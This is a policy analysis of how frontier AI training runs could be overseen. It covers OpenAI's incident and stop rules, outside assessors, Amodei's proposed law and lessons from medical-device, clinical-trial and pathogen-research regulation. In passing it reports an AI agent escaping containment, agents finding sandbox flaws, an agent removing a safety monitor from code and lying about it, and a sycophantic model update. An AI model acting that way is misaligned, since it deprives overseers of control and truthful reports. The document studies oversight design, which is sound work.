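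After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause in the training. They can retrain without a suspected cause, or resample the model's behaviour from the same point to see how often the problem recurs. Employees can ask for the raw records. OpenAI says it will publish the conclusions after the investigation and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

thezvi thought that full implementation would put OpenAI miles ahead of current practice, but that it would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff too, so that the power to stop a run doesn't sit at one level of management. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when the safeguards block it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. That seems right. A team that counts only successful escapes learns about its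 model's intentions last.

Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes RL must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents, when it should first be able to guarantee that its models will not interfere with other people's systems. The guidelines include no such guarantee. Any of the three senior leaders could insist on one, but none of them has to.

### From guidelines to a gate

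At publication OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice. In November it introduced a new stop mechanism, Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case.

Each job gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor has ordered a stop, the job gets no more output. If Control Room itself breaks down, every request fails, so the research stops rather than running unsupervised.

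This enforces the rule better than a policy document would, because a researcher who forgets it can't get any output. But the software can check only that an approved case exists, and the quality of the case depends on the people who approved it. OpenAI runs too many research jobs for the chief scientist to review each one, so a single case probably covers many of them. The approval itself may then matter less than how far a job can differ from its case before it needs a new one.

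The gate also mostly does not apply to pretraining, because a model that is only learning to predict text is not acting as an agent. Staff who test its checkpoints with tools would still need a case for those tests.

A model must pass safety reviews before internal use and again before release, and the protections differ at each stage, according to OpenAI's post of 18 November. In the research stage, the company assumes that it cannot yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies on sandboxes and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. In internal deployment, according to ITHome, employees can let the model use the internet, Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure. The research stage withholds this access, which is a good reason to review the model before internal deployment.

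The stages fit a model that moves through them in one direction, but a team may take a model that employees already use, train it further and return it to them. The Frontier Governance Framework allows for "lighter-touch" tests when OpenAI releases an updated model, but says that the company "may" conduct them. A cautious version of the stage rule would treat every return to training as a return to the first stage.

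### Outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its work from inside. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and OpenAI says they complement its safety cases. Depending on the assessment, the organisations can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

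thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the details of Apollo's part. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and assess four claims. The first is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. The others are that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first claim, Apollo's evidence includes records of interventions in training. An outsider will therefore be able to compare what a team did during a run with what it said it would do, at least for the models OpenAI selects.

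OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi points out that this access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. The assessors report their findings, but the published terms don't give them a veto.

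### Amodei's five principles

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei calls for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest account of the essay's five principles.

Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model, start using one internally or release one, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, and Mynavi News adds that they would have to follow clear procedures to do so. Companies would also give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, an arrangement Amodei compares to bank supervision.

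The fourth principle is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to develop its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. If training finished on 1 December, the model could not help develop its successor until 30 January at the earliest. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which in this example would end on 15 December. The aim is to give people time to study a model before it helps build another, and to keep AI from building its own successors with no human involvement.

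The fifth principle would let the authorities block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. He doesn't propose values for the thresholds, which a qualified agency would set.

The table compares these ideas with the rules already described. OpenAI is the only company it covers, because OpenAI's training rules are the most detailed.

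| Moment | Laws in force or about to be | OpenAI's own rules | Amodei's proposed law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining starts | Notice to the European Commission if the model will pass the compute threshold | Security for the weights; no safety case | Risk assessment; regulators could block the run |
| RL starts or resumes | No separate approval | Safety case, dissent and individual vetoes | Regulators could block the run |
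| Staff start using the model | Some duties, mainly about evading oversight | Safety review | Risk assessment; regulators could block the use |
| Release | Published risk reports | Safety review | Assessment and outside tests; regulators could block the release |
| The model helps build its successor | No waiting period | No fixed waiting period | Wait of 60 to 90 days |

The largest difference is in the first row. An assessment at the start of pretraining would have to address alignment before there is any model to test. It could cover the data, the planned post-training and how similar models turned out. Security and monitoring are easier to assess then, because assessors can check whether those systems exist. The capability thresholds raise a similar problem to alignment, because a regulator would have to either apply them before the run using a forecast or stop the run partway.

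The waiting period also needs a definition of when training ends, because developers keep revising models after release, sometimes every few weeks. If each revision restarted the waiting period, a company could hardly use its latest models for research. But a company could release a weak version early, wait out the period, and then improve the model if only the first version counted. The proposal deals with part of this by covering only models that are much more capable than earlier ones, but someone still has to decide how large the gain in capability must be.

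### The replies

thezvi supports independent audits of the risk assessments but asks who would do them and who would decide whether a report was good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that a company determined to game it would find difficult. His suspicion extends to Anthropic, because of its two frameworks. In his view, embedded evaluators could be a partial answer. Without them, a duty to write an assessment before training could end up as a duty to produce a document.

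Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that the regulator would be a single point of failure. Le Pogam says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects rules for frontier laboratories to favour incumbents, who can afford the lawyers and would help to write the rules. Limiting the law to frontier companies spares small firms the cost, so that objection applies mainly to a company trying to join the frontier. The point about officials is harder to answer, because the value of a power to block training depends on the agency's judgement, and the agency would rely on the companies for much of its information.

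Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's voluntary steps are impossible to verify. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and the company itself decides which research counts as safety. But the same piece contains some evidence that pretraining was delayed. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this sceptic believes that something changed. Securities law gave outsiders better grounds for believing in the delay than any AI law did.

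Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes it as a set of shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass one. As in Pachocki's post, the limits would be based mainly on perplexity. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it went far beyond what people can understand.

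Amodei's proposed law would call for an assessment whenever a new frontier model starts training, even if it turned out no more capable than the last. Under OpenAI's proposal, a run that stayed below the limit would need no special review, and one that approached it might have to stop partway through while the company made its case. OpenAI's version would lead to fewer reviews, but it needs a measurement that works during training and that rivals accept. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

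Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. It could give the companies a common form for safety cases.

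## How do medicine and pathogen research approve work that will change under way?

US health agencies often approve work whose details will change later. Makers of AI medical devices can get some changes approved in advance, while sponsors of clinical trials usually ask for approval as each change comes up. Researchers who modify pathogens have to stop and report if a result is more dangerous than expected. A law on AI training could borrow from any of these arrangements, but some of their features depend on conditions that training doesn't meet.

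### Medical devices: approving an update before it exists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews riskier medical devices before sale, and a maker that significantly changes one normally has to apply again. This works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker wants to retrain whenever more data comes in. The FDA therefore also accepts predetermined change control plans, which let makers carry out preapproved modifications without a separate authorisation for each one, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The maker submits the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews both together.

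FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain a description of the modifications, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact.

The description lists the changes the maker plans to make. The FDA wants a limited number, each specific enough to test, and they must keep the device within its intended use. Retraining the software so that it also works with a second model of ultrasound probe could qualify, but "improve the algorithm" would be too vague.

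The modification protocol describes how the maker will carry out each change. It covers where the new data will come from, how staff will keep test data separate from training data, what score the new version must reach, and how the maker will release it and tell users. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and how the changes might affect one another.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020 and later singled out for its use of such a plan. The software analyses the ultrasound picture and shows the user how to move the probe to get a usable view of the heart. In one study, eight nurses with no experience of heart ultrasound used it to scan 240 patients. Cardiologists judged the images good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 98.8% of the patients.

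For example, with invented numbers, a plan for a device like this could let the maker retrain the software for a second probe and release the update without asking the FDA again, if cardiologists accept the images from at least 95% of 240 new patients. The maker could release the update if they accept the images from 230 patients (95.8%), but would have to keep selling the old version if they accept 225 (93.8%). The FDA doesn't examine the retrained software before release, because it has already approved the test and the pass mark.

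The plan covers only the changes it describes. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission. A maker that wanted its heart software to diagnose lung disease would have to apply again, however well the new version performed.

### Clinical trials: approving changes one at a time

The protocol of a clinical trial sets out who can take part, what dose they get and how researchers will measure the result. In the United States, a drug company that wants to make a significant change to a protocol has to submit an amendment to the FDA and get it approved by an institutional review board (an ethics committee) before making the change. The one exception is a change that removes an apparent immediate hazard to participants, which the company can make at once and report to the FDA and the board afterwards.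 For example, if a dose turns out to cause dangerous drops in blood pressure, doctors can stop giving it the same day.

Protocol amendments are very common. Getz, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact*, studied 950 protocols and 2,188 amendments for the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. The share of protocols with at least one amendment rose from 57% in 2015 to 76%, and the mean number of amendments per protocol from 2.1 to 3.3. That mean probably leaves out most of the protocols without amendments, since 2,188 amendments across all 950 protocols would average 2.3. *Shining a Light on the Inefficiencies in Amendment Implementation* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2023) gives a higher mean, 3.5, for large, late-stage Phase III trials.

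An earlier Tufts study of 3,410 protocols, also reported in Applied Clinical Trials, found an average of 2.5 amendments per completed protocol and 6.9 changes per amendment. That is about 17 changes to a plan that a regulator and an ethics committee had already accepted.

Amending a trial protocol is slow. Getz and colleagues found that an average of 260 days passed between noticing the need for an amendment and the last approval. Hospitals in the same trial worked from different versions of the protocol for an average of 215 days. CenterWatch's *Protocol Amendments Continue to Increase, Report Shows* defines a substantial amendment as one that needs both approval and renewed consent from participants, which explains part of the delay.

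The companies deemed 77% of the amendments unavoidable, and the most common reasons were requests from regulators and changes in study strategy. The companies had written the original protocols, so they may have overstated this share. Still, drug companies have run trials for decades and have strong financial reasons to get the protocol right the first time. There is little reason to expect AI developers, whose methods change every few months, to do much better.

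### Adaptive designs: paying for flexibility in advance

A sponsor can avoid some amendments by writing possible changes into the protocol. In an adaptive design, the protocol specifies what the sponsor may change, when, and on what evidence. The sponsor might stop the trial early if the drug is clearly working, drop a dose that is doing badly, or enroll more patients.

This flexibility can make false positives more likely. Suppose a drug does nothing. Analysts normally declare success if the p-value, the probability that a useless drug would give a result at least this extreme, is below 0.05, so they will wrongly declare success 5% of the time. If they analyse the data halfway through as well as at the end, and accept a success at either point, they will do so about 8.3% of the time. To bring this back to 5%, they must require stronger evidence at each analysis, and the trial must be larger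 to have the same chance of detecting a drug that works.

The table shows the effect of adding analyses to a trial that would need 400 patients with a single analysis. The figures are for the Pocock design, in which the analyses are equally spaced and all use the same threshold.

| Number of analyses | Chance of being fooled if each uses 0.05 | Threshold that keeps the total at 5% | Maximum number of patients |
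| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.050 | 400 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.029 | about 444 |
| 3 | 10.7% | 0.022 | about 466 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 0.016 | about 492 |

With two analyses, a drug that works as well as expected has a 46% chance of passing at the halfway point, when the trial has 222 patients. Trials of such a drug would need about 341 patients on average, instead of 400. If the drug doesn't work, the sponsor will usually pay for all 444 patients.

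Regulators accept this because they can check the calculation before the first patient enrols. If the sponsor looked at the results and then decided to add a second analysis, nobody could say how often that procedure would be wrong. Many trials also have an independent data monitoring committee that sees the results as they come in. The sponsor's staff running the trial don't see them, so they can't adjust the trial in response to a disappointing trend.

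A developer that tests successive checkpoints of a model until one passes a safety test has the same problem as analysts who look at trial data several times. It could fairly easily adopt the trial designers' remedy by stating in advance how many checkpoints it will test and setting a stricter pass mark if it plans to test more of them.

### Pathogen research: stopping when the result is worse than expected

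Some experiments, often called gain-of-function research, make a virus or bacterium more dangerous, by accident or on purpose. Researchers run them to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic, for example, or to develop vaccines. Nobody can be sure beforehand what a modified pathogen will do, so US oversight requires a review before the work starts and requires researchers to stop if the result passes a set threshold.

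US rules on pathogen research have been changing. A 2024 policy was to merge oversight of research that others could misuse with oversight of enhanced pandemic pathogens from 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order requiring its science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function work. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH also asked researchers to look for such work in their existing projects and find safe ways to halt it.

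The White House missed its deadline for the replacement policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the new policy, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of producing one of them counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if the consequences for society could be seriously bad, and it can't receive federal money. If an outcome is only possible, the work counts as "potential" gain-of-function research and may go ahead after review.

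For potential cases, the lead scientist and a committee at the research institution write a risk mitigation plan, including changes to the experiments that should prevent the dangerous outcome. A single independent federal body then reviews the plan, ideally within 90 days, and advises the funding agency. Once the work starts, the committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan. The committee can modify the plan, but must send any changes to the agency for approval.

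The scientist has to keep checking the work against the definitions and halt it if the risk rises. If the research may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The scientist and the institution can lose their current federal funding, and be barred from new life-sciences funding for up to five years, for failing to "recognize and report" such a result.

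This duty is strong, but it depends on the judgement of the person with the most to lose from stopping. As a check, institutions must certify the scientists' statements, and the federal body may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project raises no concern. Even if it audited the full 25% at random and recognised every false statement it audited, a scientist who made a single false statement would have at least a 75% chance of not being caught.

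The categories are also broadly defined. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports a warning from ASM, a society of microbiologists, that shutting down several of them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would prefer investment in safer facilities and training to a prohibition.

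The system was not yet working as designed in the autumn of 2026. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), all projects flagged since the executive order stay paused until NIH issues its own implementation rules. Agencies had 120 days to publish guidance, until 17 November, though another passage of the policy allows 180. NIH does not appear to have published its guidance by early December. By then, scientists with flagged projects had been waiting more than a year for a procedure that could let their work resume.

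Reporting rules for laboratory accidents are easier to apply. NIH currently requires institutions to report significant problems within 30 days and some exposures immediately. A draft replacement would require them to report any incident in the two highest levels of containment laboratory, even a potential exposure (NIH, 2026). A technician who tears a glove in such a laboratory wouldn't have to judge whether the consequences for society could be seriously bad.

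### The EcoHealth grant

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied viruses in wild animals, used part of an NIH grant to fund work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In 2016 it proposed making chimeric viruses, which combine parts of different bat coronaviruses, and testing them in mice engineered to carry the human version of a protein that such viruses use to enter cells.

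NIH decided that EcoHealth's proposal didn't need a special review for enhanced pandemic pathogens because the bat viruses had not been shown to infect humans, according to a letter it sent to a member of Congress (NIH, 2021). "Out of an abundance of caution", it added a condition to the grant. EcoHealth had to report immediately if a virus grew ten times as much as expected, and NIH would then review the work again. *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022), from members of Congress to the head of NIH, says that the condition also required EcoHealth to stop the experiments.

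| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 2016 | NIH approves the mouse experiments with the growth condition |
| April 2018 | EcoHealth submits its report on the fourth year of the grant |
| September 2019 | The report on the fifth year is due |
| August 2021 | EcoHealth submits the fifth-year report |
| 20 October 2021 | NIH tells Congress that EcoHealth broke the condition |
| 26 October 2021 | EcoHealth replies to NIH and disputes this |
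| January 2023 | The government's auditors publish their findings |
| May 2024 | The US health department suspends EcoHealth's federal funding |
| January 2025 | The department bars EcoHealth from federal funding for five years |

In the experiment at issue, mice infected with one of the chimeric viruses became sicker than mice infected with the natural one. NIH said that the virus had exceeded the growth limit and that EcoHealth had failed to report this right away. It gave EcoHealth five days to hand over all its unpublished data.

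EcoHealth said it had included the mouse results in its fourth-year report in April 2018 and that NIH had not objected. It also denied that the result met the condition. The chimeric viruses had been more abundant in the mice's lungs in the first days after infection, but according to EcoHealth the difference had disappeared by days six to eight. It added that the researchers had counted copies of the viral genome, which isn't the same as measuring how much live virus had grown. EcoHealth blamed the late report on a problem with NIH's online system, but NIH said it found no evidence of one.

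The health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) blamed both NIH and EcoHealth. Its report *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* found that NIH had given only limited guidance on how to comply with the condition. NIH could conclude that the virus had passed the limit only from the fifth-year report, which was late, and it hadn't followed up on that report until nearly two years after the due date. The Intercept (2023) reports that the auditors also thought EcoHealth should have reported the result immediately, and that it failed to do so partly because of the limited guidance.

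The dispute became linked to the question of how Covid-19 began, which made it harder to judge calmly. NIH and prominent scientists say these experiments could not have caused the pandemic, because the viruses were genetically too distant from the one that did. Becerra (2022), the health secretary at the time, also relayed NIH's assurance that it had never approved coronavirus research that would have made the viruses more transmissible or lethal to humans. That assurance covers only what NIH had approved, and the condition was meant for results NIH had not foreseen.

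NIH seems to have the better case on the condition itself. A grantee that sees a surprising result close to a stopping limit should ask, and a yearly report isn't an immediate one. But the condition was badly written for a rule with such serious consequences. It set the limit at ten times without specifying the day or method for measuring growth, so two competent virologists could have looked at the same mice and disagreed about whether to stop.

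The result also had to pass through several people to reach NIH. Scientists in Wuhan did the experiment, EcoHealth was responsible for reporting on it, and an NIH official had to read the report. After Covid-19 broke out, the Wuhan institute stopped cooperating, so EcoHealth couldn't fully monitor the work it was responsible for.

### Where AI training has an agreed measure

A change control plan works for heart ultrasound because a bad update shows up as bad images, and cardiologists largely agree on what a bad image is. Some changes to pretraining are similarly easy to judge. When the Marin team added QK-Norm to its unstable 32-billion-weight model, the loss recovered within 300 steps. A developer could write such a repair into a plan, with limits on how far the loss may rise and how long it may take to recover. A reviewer could then approve the repair without knowing whether anyone would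 need it.

The approach is weaker for changes whose main risk is to the model's behaviour. If OpenAI had used a change control plan based on the tests it already had, it would still have released the sycophantic GPT-4o update and could have said that it followed an approved procedure. A medical device also has one intended use, which limits what can go wrong, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything.

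The FDA's attention to how changes combine would also be useful in AI training. Assessing the GPT-4o changes together might have led someone to ask how the new user-approval signal would affect the main reward signal. That still depends on someone thinking of the right risk, but requiring developers to consider how changes combine would take little effort.

### Too many changes, and too little time

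Getting each change approved separately, as trial sponsors do, would not work for most of AI training. A trial amendment takes 260 days on average, long enough for the Olmo 3 team to have repeated its 56-day project more than four times. An AI regulator could be much faster, because trial amendments have to wait for ethics committees and for patients to renew their consent. But even a one-week approval would be slow for a team that repairs RL environments every day.

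The number of changes is a problem even if each approval is quick. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for repair. If a mix had 1,000 environments (the real number isn't public), that would be more than 100 changes in about a month. In the older Tufts study, a typical trial protocol had about 17 changes in its whole life. A reviewer who had to approve 100 changes a month would probably either stop reading them or delay them all.

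Clinical trial rules handle changes during a trial partly by separating significant changes from minor ones. This is harder for AI training, because the size of a change to a grader is a poor guide to its effect. A reviewer could still ask developers to get approval for a few kinds of change, such as giving the model internet access or letting a grader see the model's written reasoning, and accept a log of the rest.

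Unlike trial sponsors, AI developers can switch every job to a new grader at once, so they should never have 215 days in which different sites use different versions.

The exception for immediate hazards also seems worth copying. If Anthropic had needed to wait for permission before its February 2026 rollback, it would have had to continue the faulty training or leave the processors idle. The exception should be as narrow as it is in medicine, where it covers hazards to patients but not to the trial. When Marin's run was failing, the danger was to the team's model and budget, so the exception would not have allowed the team to add QK-Norm without approval.

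### Who has to report

In all these systems, the people doing the work are usually the first to see a problem. Medicine has better safeguards than pathogen research in case they don't report it. Doctors report serious side effects to the drug company, which must report the unexpected ones to the FDA, usually within 15 days, and a monitoring committee may be looking at the same data. In the EcoHealth case, NIH depended on a single report from an organisation that had reasons to want the work to continue.

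An AI company is in some ways worse placed than EcoHealth, because one organisation trains the model, designs the tests and decides whether a result is reportable. But an AI company can record far more automatically. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the escape of 20 September 2026 within 15 minutes, without anyone having to admit a bad result. An outside assessor could compare such a record with the company's reports, if the staff running the model couldn't edit the record.

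Automatic records help much less when nobody has defined what counts as a problem. OpenAI's testers had no rule for deciding whether their unease about the new GPT-4o was worth reporting. EcoHealth had a rule, but there was disagreement about whether the result met it. A condition for an AI run such as "stop if the model becomes more deceptive" would lead to the same disagreement. To make it usable, the developer would have to specify the test, the checkpoint for comparison, the number of conversations, the size of the increase that counts, and who outside the training team gets the result.

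The penalty is also hard to copy for AI. NIH could enforce its condition because it was paying for the research, and the 2026 policy still covers only institutions that take federal money, but private investors pay for most frontier AI training. A government could threaten to keep a model off the market, as the FDA can with a device, but that would do little to deter a company that trains a model mainly for its own staff to use.

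## Which commitments can a reviewer approve in advance, and which only later?

A reviewer can approve a commitment before a run if the developer controls whether it is kept, a breach would be visible, and its effect on risk does not depend on results that nobody has seen yet. Ceilings on compute and loss, bans on certain data and tasks, containment, test dates, stopping rules and record-keeping mostly qualify. Commitments about the finished model's abilities and behaviour do not, so a reviewer can approve them only once the model exists. A few decisions, such as whether to resume after a safety stop, have to be made during the run.

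No law or company policy uses these conditions in this form. The best argument for them is that they sort the events of 2025 and 2026 sensibly.

### Control, visibility and independence

A developer controls how it trains a model but only partly controls the result. It can promise to keep manuals on nerve agents out of the training data, but not that the model will have no knowledge of nerve agents, because the model may derive that knowledge from ordinary chemistry. If a reviewer held the developer to a promise about the model's knowledge, the developer might breach it through bad luck alone, and penalties for that would discourage developers from testing.

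A breach is visible if two people with the same records would agree that it happened. They could agree on a breach of "No job in this run will have a route to the live internet" if somebody keeps the network logs, but not on a breach of "We will train responsibly." The logs must also be out of reach of the staff and models they describe. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it.

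The hardest condition to apply is that a commitment must not depend on results the reviewer hasn't seen yet. One way to check is to imagine the weakest and strongest models the run could plausibly produce, and ask whether the reviewer would want the commitment kept in both cases. The reviewer would want to keep a ban on live internet access during training either way, but not a promise that code will make up 30% of the data, because nobody knows beforehand whether 30% is safer than 35%, and the developer may learn something during the run that justifies a change.

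Few commitments are completely independent of the run's results. Whether a sandbox is strong enough depends on how good the model becomes at escaping, and OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in its sandboxes during the September pause. A reviewer can still approve the sandbox beforehand, because a strong one is better than a weak one for any model. But the approval should lapse if the new model is much better at breaking out than the models that tested the sandbox.

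Advance approval permits a developer to start the run under certain conditions. It does not establish that the model will be safe, because before the run a reviewer has only the developer's forecasts, and nobody can yet forecast a model's behaviour.

### The plan, element by element

The table applies the three conditions to each plan element. Some elements need more than one row because their parts get different answers.

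| Plan element | Control | Visibility | Independence | When to approve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes, in the saved weights | Mostly | Before, as a limit |
| Tokenizer | Yes | Yes | Yes, little bearing on risk | Developer's choice |
| Compute budget | Yes | Yes, if records cover every job | Yes, as a ceiling | Before |
| Compute budget: loss limit | Yes, by stopping | Only with the reviewer's own test text | Only near levels people have studied | Before |
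| Data: banned material | Yes | Yes, except small amounts | Yes | Before |
| Data: mixture | Yes | Yes | No | Developer's choice, logged |
| Schedule | Yes | Yes | Yes, little bearing on risk | Developer's choice, logged |
| RL tasks: banned tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before |
| RL tasks: repairs to existing environments | Yes | Yes, if logged | No | Developer's choice, logged and sampled |
| RL tasks: new kinds of environment | Yes | Yes | No | During |
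| Evaluations: dates and methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before |
| Evaluations: results | No | Yes, with access to transcripts | No | After |
| Safeguards, including records | Yes | Yes, through logs and trial attacks | Mostly | Before |
| Stopping rules | Yes, if a drill shows that they work | Yes | Yes | Before |
| Stopping rules: resuming after a stop | Yes | Yes | No | During |
| Release criteria: minimum standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before |
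| Release criteria: chosen checkpoint, abilities and behaviour | Partly | Only through tests | No | After |

A reviewer can leave the data mixture to the developer, even though it affects what the model can do. The reviewer has no good basis for preferring one set of percentages to another, and the developer would probably change whatever percentages the reviewer approved.

A reviewer could approve any architecture in advance except one that makes the model reason in a form people cannot read, because such a model would defeat the monitors that companies now rely on. The developer could then add something like QK-Norm without asking.

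### Approving ceilings, bans and stopping rules

A compute ceiling is simple to state, but it has to cover every job, including those whose results the developer throws away. Pachocki, Altman and Brockman want a loss limit, which a developer can keep to by measuring the loss during the run and stopping in time. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that the criteria for passing the first limit focus on how well people can monitor a model.

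The timing is awkward because the loss often drops quickly when the learning rate comes down. A run that stayed well above the limit for two months could fall below it in the last few days, and merging checkpoints could lower the loss further. A plan could handle both problems by applying the limit throughout the run to merged checkpoints like the ones NVIDIA used as previews.

Outsiders would find it hard to detect a breach of a loss limit today. InfoCom notes that third parties cannot verify OpenAI's published values. A reviewer would need its own test text that no developer had seen.

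A reviewer has some idea of what a loss limit of about 0.76 would allow, because OpenAI has already worked with models at that level. A limit of 0.68 would allow abilities that Pachocki says he can't predict. A limit approved in advance should therefore stay close to levels that people have already studied, and move only after they have studied a model at the new level. It would still need to be combined with limits on RL, which the base model's loss doesn't reflect.

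Reviewers need to check a ban on training data at the point where the data reaches the model. Marin's leaked test questions came from an old copy of the data on the cluster, so a reviewer who looked only at the corrected code would have concluded that the ban was working. Searching the text that the software served would have found the questions.

Test schedules work better when they are tied to training progress rather than calendar dates, because restarts and pauses shift the dates. For example, a developer could commit to running a full set of behaviour tests every 250 RL steps, which would have meant nine rounds over Olmo 3.1 Think's 2,300 steps.

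Stopping rules are the most useful commitment for a reviewer to rehearse. Before the run, staff could trigger a false alert in a small job and time how long the job takes to stop. This drill would probably have shown before 20 September 2026 that the automatic stop OpenAI's staff were counting on would not happen.

### Decisions that come up during the run

The developer should need approval for each new kind of RL environment, but not for each new environment. An environment could count as a new kind if it gives the model access it has never had in training, such as to a live network or another company's software. It could also count if it trains an ability that no earlier environment trained, or uses a type of grader that nobody has reviewed. Under this definition, a thousand more programming exercises would need no approval, but an exercise in attacking a network might.

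A badly missed forecast also calls for a decision. A loss much higher than expected is mainly a commercial problem for the developer, but a much lower one may mean the model has abilities for which nobody has prepared safeguards. The plan has to specify how far below the forecast the loss must fall to trigger a decision, and the best guide is the developer's own forecasting record. The Delphi team's average error was 0.018 on losses that were probably around 2, or roughly 1%. If OpenAI's forecasts were about as good, its typical error at a loss of 0.76 would be about 0.007, and a miss of 0.02 would be a reasonable trigger. A trigger of 0.05 would be too loose, because only about 0.04 separates OpenAI's first models below 0.80 from the one that solved open mathematics problems.

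Resuming a run after a stop needs its own decision because a stop usually means that the plan missed something. A plan can set minimum conditions for resuming, but it can't settle in advance whether they will be enough. OpenAI's August hold is a fairly good model, because the company wanted evidence from smaller runs before going ahead with its largest one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The hold lacked a decision-maker outside the company, or at least a clear public account of who had decided.

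A reviewer can approve the finished model's abilities and behaviour, and the choice of checkpoint, only after training. The reviewer can approve the rule for choosing a checkpoint beforehand, but has to examine the chosen one on fresh tests before anyone relies on it. This review should follow each stretch of post-training, not only the first release, since the sycophantic GPT-4o update came almost a year after GPT-4o's launch.

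### How many approvals one run would have needed

Marin published the step at which it made almost every change to the training run of its 32-billion-weight model, so the run is a good case for estimating how often a developer would have to ask permission. The log contains 12 deliberate changes.

The table counts the approvals the team needs under three rules. The strictest requires approval for every change. The second requires it only for changes to the architecture, the optimizer or the data. The loosest requires it only for going outside limits declared at the start. Marin declared no such limits, so the table uses invented ones: no test questions in the data, a conventional architecture with at most 33 billion weights, and at most 7.1 trillion tokens of training in total. The token limit is 10% more than the final model used, and discarded training counts toward it.

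| Step | Change | Every change | Named elements | Outside limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18,500 | Smaller batch after losing hardware | Yes | No | No |
| 21,010 | Original batch restored on new hardware | Yes | No | No |
| 56,400 | Tighter gradient clipping | Yes | No | No |
| 72,233 | Filter for unusually large updates | Yes | No | No |
| Before 80,000 | Rule to skip outlying updates | Yes | No | No |
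| 80,000 | Optimizer's memory rebuilt (discarded) | Yes | No | No |
| 80,000 | New optimizer, Muon (discarded) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 80,000 | QK-Norm added | Yes | Yes | No |
| 160,000 | First cooldown with a richer mixture (discarded) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 160,000 | Cooldown restarted with a better shuffle | Yes | No | Yes |
| 160,000 | Contaminated mathematics data replaced | Yes | Yes | No |
| 174,000 | Python code added | Yes | Yes | No |
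| | **Approvals needed** | **12** | **5** | **1** |

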